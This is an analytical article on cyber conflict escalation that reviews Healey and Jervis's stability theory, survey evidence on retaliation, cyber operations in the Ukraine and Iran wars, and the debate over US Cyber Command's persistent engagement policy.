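A first strike depends on surprise, yet Healey and Jervis found no mention of the word "surprise" in the Pentagon's cyber strategies going back to 2006. Scholars did use the word, but with several different meanings, and separating these shows which ones are relevant to war.

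| Meaning of surprise | Example | Mechanism it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and concealment | Attackers hide behind proxy groups | Mostly tactical, with little effect on escalation |
| The unexpected | North Korea attacks Sony, a film studio | Spark |
| Speed | The SQL Slammer worm of 2003 knocks out large parts of the internet within minutes | Spark |
| Audacity | Russia dares to use its methods on an American election | Spark |
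| Use at the start of a war | Israel apparently hides its aircraft from Syrian radar before a 2007 air strike | Escalation Inversion |

Surprise can also come from a state's own side. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US Navy commanders followed standard procedure and used depth charges to keep down Soviet submarines, which carried nuclear weapons. In the next such crisis, hackers on each side will already be inside the other's networks, and many of them will be proxies whom their governments only loosely control. One of them could cause an escalation that no leader had chosen, even if no one had calculated that striking first would bring an advantage.

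### A firebreak or an invitation

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, to test how the victim of a first strike would react. According to their summary on the political science website Good Authority, each person read about a cyber attack, an air strike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure, with damage that varied from mild to severe. When the cyber attack killed thousands of people, 42% were willing to retaliate with air strikes, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear attack.

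Kreps and Schneider saw this as a firebreak that keeps cyber conflict from spreading to physical force. Healey and Jervis drew the more worrying conclusion that a rival has more reason to try a cyber attack if Americans will not take even a deadly one as seriously as a bombing. Kreps and Schneider saw this problem too, writing in a passage quoted by The Washington Post that deterrence depends on a willingness to escalate "which appears lacking in the cyber domain".

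The two readings are compatible, since one concerns the victim's restraint and the other an attacker who counts on it. But the numbers don't strongly support either one. A gap of 13 percentage points is a narrow firebreak, and an attacker who saw that four in ten Americans wanted to bomb him would be foolish to take that as encouragement. The scenarios also varied the weapon and the damage but not how close the country already was to war, which is the condition that situational cyber stability depends on.

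*Responding to uncertainty*, a later survey experiment, argues that an attack's covertness matters more than its means or its damage. It focuses on how certain the victim is of who did it and how soon the victim finds out. If certainty makes people more willing to retaliate, restraint would be less likely after a strike on the eve of an expected war, because there would be one obvious suspect.

### What happens after the first blow?

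Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, doubts that a surprise cyber attack would achieve much. Hackers cannot occupy territory, and he asks how the first attack would produce lasting political gain. He expects the victims to hit back, perhaps with conventional forces, while they are still trying to restore power. In the calculation above, his view makes *G* small and *C* large.

Healey and Jervis reply that an attacker might have other aims. A sharp attack could test whether the rival really cares about the issue in dispute. It could also keep the rival off balance while the attacker's troops moved. And as Emily Goldman and two co-authors had suggested, it could present the United States with a fait accompli with few deaths, leaving its leaders to choose between starting a war and accepting a compromise.

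Pearl Harbor is the better reply to Freedman. Japan had no good answer to his question in 1941, and attacked anyway because its leaders thought war was coming and their position would only get worse. Freedman gives good reasons why a first strike would be unwise, but the Inversion requires only that somebody desperate thinks otherwise. This defence, though, makes the theory depend on misjudgement, which is hard to predict.

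### Ukraine and Iran

Recent wars allow a partial test. It matters whether cyber attacks came early, but also whether they hastened the war or merely accompanied it.

In Ukraine, cyber attacks seem to have accompanied the Russian invasion. In *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel counts Ukraine among the campaigns in which cyber effects mattered most at the start. But Russia had massed troops on the border for months before it invaded in February 2022, and it did not need a cyber attack to hasten the invasion.

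Two weeks into the invasion, Healey was more worried about a wider war. Russia might answer sanctions by disrupting Western banks or gas terminals. Western leaders who had ruled out a no-fly zone as too risky might hack Russian military networks to prevent massacres, assuming this was safe. He put the chance of cyber conflict escalating into a war between Russia and NATO at less than 10%. No such war followed, but since he had considered one unlikely, that is little evidence for or against his estimate.

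The American side of the Iran war is better documented. At a briefing on 2 March 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers" in the attack. They disrupted Iranian communications and sensors as the bombing began, but President Donald Trump had already decided on war. The briefing transcript, the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, shows that he had given the final order the previous afternoon, after a 30-day build-up and months or years of planning.

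Hacking helped set the hour of the attack on Iran, though the forces were already in place. According to Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, the United States and Israel chose their moment when they learned that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be meeting senior officials on Saturday morning. Hacked traffic cameras and phone networks confirmed that the meeting was going ahead. The attackers faced a kind of use-or-lose pressure, but they risked losing a target rather than their access to the hacked systems.

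The same war supports the belief that cyber attacks are most useful at the start. About four hours in, Iran cut off the internet nationwide. Uren doubts that hacking was the only reason, but he suggests that the better a cyber campaign works, the more likely the victim is to shut down its own internet.

The Record reported that American forces had also used cyber operations in the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. All three cases involve a strong attacker and a much weaker victim. The United States had little reason to fear that Iran or Venezuela would disable its forces first, so the mutual fear central to the Inversion was missing. Fischerkeller had found no militarized crisis between two nuclear-armed peers in the historical record, and these cases do not add one.

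American boasting, however, has grown louder. According to Lawfare, Trump took credit for the blackout in Caracas after the Venezuela raid, attributing it to "a certain expertise that we have". If Healey's gunfighter argument is right, rivals stronger than Venezuela will have drawn conclusions from this.

Pull Out the Big Guns fits the Iran war better. In November 2026, Political Wire's *Iran's New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc* quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Iran, long considered a second-tier cyber threat, was showing "a new level of aggression". By then, attackers who were probably Iranian had disrupted water systems in at least 12 American states.

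Nikita Shah argues in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the attacks on water systems were opportunism rather than escalation. The attackers exploited default passwords and equipment that owners had left exposed to the internet, sometimes through access dating back to January 2025, before the war. Iranian hackers had also targeted American water systems in 2013 and 2023. Even so, an attack on this scale is bolder than those, whatever the quality of the hacking. Shah also thinks that middle-ranking operators may have acted without orders from a leadership that the war had fractured, which is close to what Healey and Jervis feared from loosely controlled teams.

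### Remedies for a crisis

Some of Healey and Jervis's remedies would make a first strike less rewarding. They want states to protect the systems a rival would most like to blind or disarm: nuclear weapons and their command networks, early-warning satellites, and cyber forces themselves. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had proposed a "thin line" of strategic forces able to survive a cyber attack. Miller told Healey and Jervis that such a force might matter as much as dispersing bombers and putting missiles on submarines had in the early Cold War. The protection only has to be good enough that no attacker could realistically hope to disarm the other side.

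Better communication might keep leaders from wrongly concluding that war is coming. The "cyber hotline" between the White House and the Kremlin can carry political messages, but Healey and Jervis thought it too slow for a fast-moving crisis. Other American links with Russia and China were mainly for swapping technical information. Healey and Jervis called for new hotlines, backed by private channels between former policymakers and senior officers.

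A hotline helps only if the person on the line knows what is going on. Healey and Jervis guessed that, of the about 1.2 million people in the US government with top-secret clearance, a few dozen knew everything the country was doing to a given rival in cyberspace and everything the rival was doing to it, so they also wanted Washington to declassify more.

Healey and Jervis had less to offer on verification. During the Cold War, each side could watch for the other's missile launches and troop movements. Cyber operations work only while they stay hidden, so neither side will agree to show them. Healey and Jervis admitted that it was "far from clear" what to recommend. They preferred to make the whole internet easier to defend, which would leave less to gain from a surprise attack.

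### Reception and revision

The paper reached a wider academic audience when Chesney, Shires and Smeets reprinted it as the first chapter of *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023). The second chapter, by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines the risk of escalation when the United States and China prepare the cyber battlefield during a crisis, a danger that Healey and Jervis had treated in general terms. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are not contests of this kind between strong, nuclear-armed rivals.

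Chesney and colleagues also questioned the goal of stability. They found only thirty political science articles from 2005 to 2020 that mentioned "cyber stability", compared with 982 on "cyber war", and complained that governments praise stability without defining it. They argued that stability for some can mean instability for others. Healey and Jervis had partly conceded this in 2020, when they wrote that rivals might see American calls for responsible behaviour as demands to accept an internet that threatened their regimes.

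After Jervis's death, Healey developed the theory with Virpratap Vikram Singh. They wrote a 2022 chapter on the future of situational cyber stability and then a handbook chapter on "amplifiers and dampeners". The Saltzman Institute called the handbook chapter's use of system theory "a very 'Jervis' approach". In a 2025 article adapted from that chapter, Healey and Singh replace the four named mechanisms with lists of forces that amplify conflict and forces that dampen it, and ask which will prevail under given conditions.

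Some of the amplifiers are new to the argument. Dozens of countries now have cyber commands, which need operations to justify their budgets. Many computers share the same flaws, so one attack can hit thousands of organizations. An attack meant to show resolve may anger the other side instead of frightening it. The dampeners include fear of retaliation, the long preparation that impressive attacks require, and defences that can work even against skilled attackers.

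The invasion of Ukraine persuaded Healey and Singh that some dampeners work only in certain situations. They wrote that states do not always want to keep cyber operations below the level of armed conflict and sometimes just want to do harm.

The revision is more modest than the 2020 paper and easier to defend. Healey and Singh think cyberspace is too complex for anyone to predict confidently which set of forces will be stronger. But they have not measured the strength of any of these forces, and neither version of the theory includes a threshold of severity above which cyber operations make a crisis worse instead of calming it.

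## The criticism of persistent engagement and defend forward

When Healey and Jervis published their paper in 2020, the US military had already based its policy on one answer to their question. In 2018 Cyber Command, which runs American military operations in cyberspace, adopted persistent engagement, which means contesting adversaries continuously instead of waiting for a serious attack. The same year, the Defense Department made the related policy of defend forward part of its strategy. That policy is to disrupt hostile activity at its source, outside American networks. The command expected this approach to make cyberspace more stable, but Healey has warned since 2018 that it might make cyberspace less stable.

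### Why constant action might bring stability

Michael Fischerkeller, Richard Harknett and Emily Goldman supplied most of the reasoning behind persistent engagement, and they call their argument cyber persistence theory. Fischerkeller works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon. Harknett teaches at the University of Cincinnati, and Goldman led the team that wrote Cyber Command's 2018 vision.

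The theory starts from the fact that networks are interconnected. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argued that this puts states in "constant contact" even when they have no particular quarrel. Cyberspace also keeps changing, so no defence or means of access works for long. A state that acts only occasionally will lose ground to one that acts continuously. Each intrusion may be too small to justify a war, but many of them together can weaken a country. Deterrence is little help because it is meant to prevent contact that is already happening.

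Persistent engagement is supposed to calm cyber conflict partly through friction. American operators get into an adversary's networks, damage the servers it attacks from and warn its targets. The adversary then has to spend time on repairs and defence that it would otherwise spend on attacks. General Nakasone, who led Cyber Command, expected this to make hacking the United States harder over time.

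The other route to stability is tacit bargaining, an idea the theorists take from the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling. Through repeated moves and countermoves, each rival learns what the other will tolerate without negotiating directly. The result is "agreed competition", in which rivals keep seeking advantage but stay below the level of armed attack.

Fischerkeller and Harknett thought that earlier scholars had exaggerated the danger of escalation by studying imagined crises instead of everyday competition. They used the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's definition of escalation as a rise in the level of conflict during an international crisis. By that definition, routine exchanges outside a crisis are only "interaction". The distinction is useful, but it doesn't address Healey and Jervis's Spark mechanism, in which routine exchanges get bad enough to cause a crisis.

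Healey and Jervis also noticed that the section on risk in Cyber Command's vision left out escalation. It covered only the strain on scarce cyber forces and the complaint that the United States was "militarizing" cyberspace. This was a large omission because the whole approach depends on the risk of escalation being low, as Schneider (2019) pointed out in *Persistent Engagement*.

### Healey's objection

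In his first reaction, published in The Cipher Brief in 2018, Healey credited Cyber Command with diagnosing cyber conflict accurately and finding an appropriate way to operate. But he thought its leaders had not allowed for the possibility that contesting adversaries in other countries' networks, year after year, might not work and might make mistakes more likely and more serious.

Healey developed this objection in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. Persistent engagement can bring stability only if friction makes adversaries move resources from attack to defence. According to Chin's summary of the article in *The Collateral Frictions of "Defending Forward"*, Healey feared they might adapt instead. If offensive tools are cheap and easy to repurpose, as many people believe, a hacking unit that loses its servers can set up new ones and hit back harder.

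Much therefore depends on which side spends and loses more. Chin, who was a law student at Yale, compares the doctrine with American investment in bombers during the Cold War, which worked because it forced the Soviet Union to spend disproportionately on air defences along its vast borders. In cyberspace the United States has more to protect than its rivals, so a long exchange of attacks could hurt it more than them. Governments keep most of the relevant figures secret, so both sides of this argument rely on what seems plausible.

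Pressure may also make adversaries less careful, even when it hurts them. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) warns that some may care more about completing a mission than about risk, and may turn to more reckless tactics or launch a tool before testing it properly.

Healey still thought some disruption was worthwhile. Cyber Command disrupted the Russian troll farm on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. He said afterwards that pundits were so absorbed in deterrence and signalling that they forgot that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you".

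James Miller, a former Pentagon official, and Neal Pollard quoted this remark in Lawfare when they judged the United States to be "on the right track". They thought the operation had reduced the risk to the election with no apparent blowback. They also expected Cyber Command to be too aggressive at times and too slow at others, and wanted it to keep testing its assumptions. One good operation is decent evidence that disruption can work for a day, but Healey's doubts are about what happens over years. He and Stuart Caudill took up the question of success in a 2020 article for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

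### How to tell whether it works

In 2018, Healey asked how long the approach would take to bring adversaries back towards accepted norms, and "how will we know it when we see it?" He and Neil Jenkins of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, proposed an answer the next year. *Rough and Ready* (Healey and Jenkins, 2019) divided the debate into "hawks", who expect American operations to tame adversaries, and "owls", who fear that the operations will provoke more attacks. In the terms that Healey shared with Jervis, hawks predict negative feedback and owls predict positive feedback, but neither group had much evidence.

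They would test the policy by watching the direction and size of any change in adversaries' behaviour. The simplest version is to count the incidents that the US government rates at level 3 or above on its five-level scale. An analyst could also count incidents like the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015. John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, had cited that theft as an example of what the new policy should deter. The most laborious version is to track one adversary's pursuit of one goal, such as China's theft of commercial secrets.

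To illustrate the test, suppose an adversary carries out 10, 12 and 14 serious attacks in the three years before the policy changes. If that trend continued, it would carry out 16, 18 and 20 in the next three years, a total of 54.

| What happens after the change | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total | Compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 65% fewer |
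| Slower rise | 15 | 15 | 16 | 46 | 15% fewer |
| Faster rise | 18 | 23 | 30 | 71 | 31% more |

A sharp fall suggests that the hawks are right, and a faster rise suggests that the owls are. A slower rise is harder to interpret. Healey and Jenkins would count it against the policy, because its supporters had promised an exceptional effect and so anything short of a sharp fall "puts the new policy in trouble". Healey was less consistent in the later *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Deterrence and Defensibility* (2024). He accepted a flatter curve as a possible sign of success, but also wrote that anything less than a strong decrease suggested that deterrence was not working as expected.

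Any of the three patterns could also appear if the policy had no effect. If an adversary attacks 20 times every year and defenders improve from noticing half of the attacks to noticing four-fifths, the recorded number rises from 10 to 16 although the adversary has changed nothing. If the attackers learn to hide better, the recorded number falls. A diplomatic agreement, a distant war or more secure software could also change the count in the same years. Truly dangerous attacks are so rare that two or three more can look like a surge.

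Healey and Jenkins suggest comparing adversaries with one another, since a technical change should affect all of them. Healey also suggests a comparison with countries such as Japan, if they have not taken the same measures. He argues that secrecy should distort counts of the most brazen and damaging attacks less, because those are usually the most visible. This argument is reasonable for blackouts but not for espionage, such as the OPM theft that Bolton himself used as an example.

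Severity is also hard to score. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian hackers exploited more than 100 targets, including government agencies, and set off one of the largest clean-up efforts ever. Healey notes that the main academic dataset would probably record it as one incident with a severity of 4 out of 10. He would prefer three broad levels: minimal and local, moderate and relevant to national security, and truly massive.

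That dataset, which Valeriano and his colleagues maintain, contains 429 incidents from 2000 to 2020, and the yearly number declines from about 2017. Healey mentioned the decline but gave it little weight because the count doesn't measure severity. He could have added that the decline began before Cyber Command changed its approach, and that some recent intrusions may not have come to light yet. Still, Healey had asked for this kind of trend line, and it does not support the owls' view.

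### Healey and Snyder on equilibrium

In September 2026 Healey returned to the subject with Jack Snyder, a Columbia political scientist he had worked with earlier on cyber conflict in crises. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) granted that disrupting adversaries might be "a sound operating concept" but thought it unlikely to produce a stable equilibrium, or at least one favourable to the United States.

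Their reasons come from older theories of why rivals show restraint. Robert Gilpin, a theorist of how great powers rise and decline, thought that projecting power gets more expensive farther from home, so expansion stops when it costs more than it brings in. In theories of the security dilemma, rivals settle down when a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attack. Healey and Snyder see nothing like either limit in cyberspace. Nuclear-style mutual deterrence has not worked there because cyber capabilities have never been destructive enough. They think such deterrence is slightly more plausible in the coming years, as artificial intelligence increases vulnerabilities and improves offence.

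Much then depends on what the rivals want. In a *balanced competition*, neither side seeks to dominate cyberspace. Each takes what it can within limits, as companies do in a lawful market, and avoids escalation because it would be too damaging and isn't needed. In a *competition for dominance*, each side also shows restraint but hopes to prevail and enforce its own rules. Giving in would mean a large loss, so both take bigger risks in the hope that the other will yield first. Agreed rules would be more valuable here, but also harder to reach.

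Healey and Snyder think cyber persistence theory describes a roughly balanced competition, while the actual rivals are competing for dominance. In their account, Vladimir Putin needs to destabilize the West to feel secure, and Xi Jinping believes he must steal technology and threaten American infrastructure. The Trump administration complained in its 2018 strategy that Americans had taken their "supremacy" in cyberspace for granted. Healey and Snyder also point out that Cyber Command's current head comes from special operations, whereas earlier commanders came from signals intelligence. One officer's career is weak evidence of national aims, but the strategy's wording is stronger evidence.

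History does not show where such contests lead. Britain forced France to back down over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898 without a war, but the great-power crises between 1905 and 1914 ended in a world war. Healey and Snyder conclude only that theorists who expect rivalry to limit itself should be humble, but the same caution applies to those who predict a spiral of escalation.

They also ask whether persistent engagement could work like tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains most by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. When Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of repeated games in 1980, the winning program, tit-for-tat, cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move.

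Tit-for-tat goes wrong when players misread each other. If one mistakes a harmless move for a defection, it defects in the next round, the other copies that in the round after, and they keep punishing each other in turn, though neither meant to start. Healey and Snyder expect such misreadings to be routine in cyberspace, where each side considers its own operations acceptable and the other's treacherous. Governments also do not act as single players, so the US military might tolerate ordinary Chinese spying while the Justice Department indicts the spies. Beijing might even count embarrassing stories in the American press as a defection.

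Fischerkeller and Harknett rely on Schelling, not Axelrod, and Healey and Snyder call tit-for-tat only the nearest analogue. But misreading is just as much of a problem for tacit bargaining, because rivals cannot learn each other's limits from moves they interpret differently.

### Eight years of results

Healey and Snyder also see no obvious reduction in adversaries' attacks eight years after Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, and they think the consequences keep getting worse. Cyber commanders tell Congress about dozens of activities but never about an adversary who backed down. To Healey and Snyder, persistent engagement looks like covering fire, which suppresses an enemy only while it continues.

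This is a fair challenge to the command's original promise, but they offer no count to support it and do not mention the fall in the academic dataset. No one can observe how many attacks there would have been without persistent engagement. The worsening consequences are weak evidence that the policy backfired, because by Healey's own account cyber conflict had been intensifying for decades before 2018.

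Their example of what works better is the American response to Chinese commercial espionage. From 2013 the Obama administration made the theft of intellectual property a central issue in its relations with China, and in 2015 the two governments agreed to limit it. The security company FireEye recorded a steep drop in intrusions by China-based groups, and senior officials from the National Security Agency and the Justice Department later confirmed the decline.

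Healey and Jenkins had been more careful about this case in 2019. They noted that Chinese hackers might have become harder to detect, that Beijing might have acted for domestic reasons, and that the remaining intrusions might have been the most important ones. Healey also acknowledged in 2024 that Chinese operations later returned to normal levels, which he and Snyder leave out. He concluded then that adversaries resume their earlier behavior unless they are engaged repeatedly through diplomacy, law enforcement or military and intelligence power. His view is close to that of the persistence theorists, though he would use more tools.

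### Defence first

Healey and Snyder want researchers to start from the equilibrium they want and work backwards to the means. They argue that if constant contact results from a lack of defensible borders, building fortifications is a more natural response than striking back. They also favour sustained political pressure, but doubt that arms control can help much, since it is hard to imagine how states would apply its usual methods to cyberspace.

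*Building a Defensible Cyberspace*, a New York Cyber Task Force report that Columbia published in 2017, makes the fullest case for fortification. It defines a defensible cyberspace as one where typical attackers struggle, defenders succeed fairly easily, and incidents are unlikely to cascade. Improvements at the source can help everyone at once. For example, Microsoft's automatic updates made it much simpler to keep computers secure. More recently, programmers have been moving to languages such as Rust, which rule out almost all the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit.

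Healey himself pointed out in 2024 that a defence-first approach is limited, because better general security mostly stops criminals, while persistent and capable states are likely to get in anyway. Better security could make those states' attacks less likely to spread, and so less dangerous, but it would not replace operations against a particular Russian or Chinese unit.

The two sides disagree about whether defence or offensive operations should come first. They disagree less about defence itself than Healey and Snyder suggest when they write that persistent engagement has "only one vocabulary", that of offensive operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett listed resilience as part of the approach in 2018, and one purpose of being in an adversary's networks is to warn the people the adversary is about to attack.

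### The theorists' replies

Supporters responded early to the fear of escalation. Nakasone insisted that proactive operations would not lead to an "all out war", according to FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad* (2020). He and a co-author also argued that inaction carried its own risks, an argument Rovner discussed in *More Aggressive and Less Ambitious* (2020). Rovner thought that Cyber Command had by then scaled back the ambitions of its 2018 vision even as its operations grew bolder.

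So far the critics' worst fears have not come true. Chatham House, the London think tank, found no evidence that persistent engagement had contributed to significant instability, though it reported a French commander's concern about "relatively aggressive" American operations. Like Valeriano and Jensen's figures on retaliation, this finding is better evidence against rapid escalation than against slow escalation. It also does not show that persistent engagement has produced the stability Cyber Command promised.

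The theorists also reject the critics' measure of success. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, argues that the aim is to limit adversaries' gains or make gains of one's own, not to change an adversary's decision to act, since cyberspace gives every state reasons to act all the time. By that standard, it is a sign of success if an adversary attacks as often as before but gains less.

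This position is coherent, and it would make a simple count of attacks the wrong test. But Cyber Command predicted in its 2018 vision that continuous engagement would compel adversaries to "reduce attacks", and Bolton defended the new operations as a form of deterrence. The theorists consider deterrence a failure in cyberspace, and Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023) worried that conflicting accounts of how it relates to persistent engagement would confuse readers. Healey's test is fair for the promises officials made, but not for the theory as the theorists now explain it. Testing the theory would require measuring what adversaries gained, which is even harder to see from outside.

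The three theorists replied in Lawfare on 26 October 2026 with *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*. They welcome criticism as a way to make their theory more precise. They add that the theory has spread into many countries' cyber strategies and beyond the military, and link to the FBI's 2026 cyber strategy. This spread shows the theory's influence, but governments can adopt an idea before anyone knows whether it works.

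### American policy in 2026

Official strategy came closest to Healey's position in 2023, when the Defense Department conceded that cyber capabilities deter little when states use them in isolation and the White House adopted a more defensible internet as a national goal. A year later, Healey found few if any public measures of whether either policy was working.

The United States released a new cyber strategy in March 2026, according to RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026). Healey and Snyder find it somewhat less dramatic about supremacy than the 2018 version. But they quote the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber saying the country "must dominate the cyber domain", and Cyber Command still describes itself as persistently engaged against the most dangerous foreign adversaries. None of the official statements they quote from 2026 discusses the risk of escalation or how to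 tell if the approach has failed.
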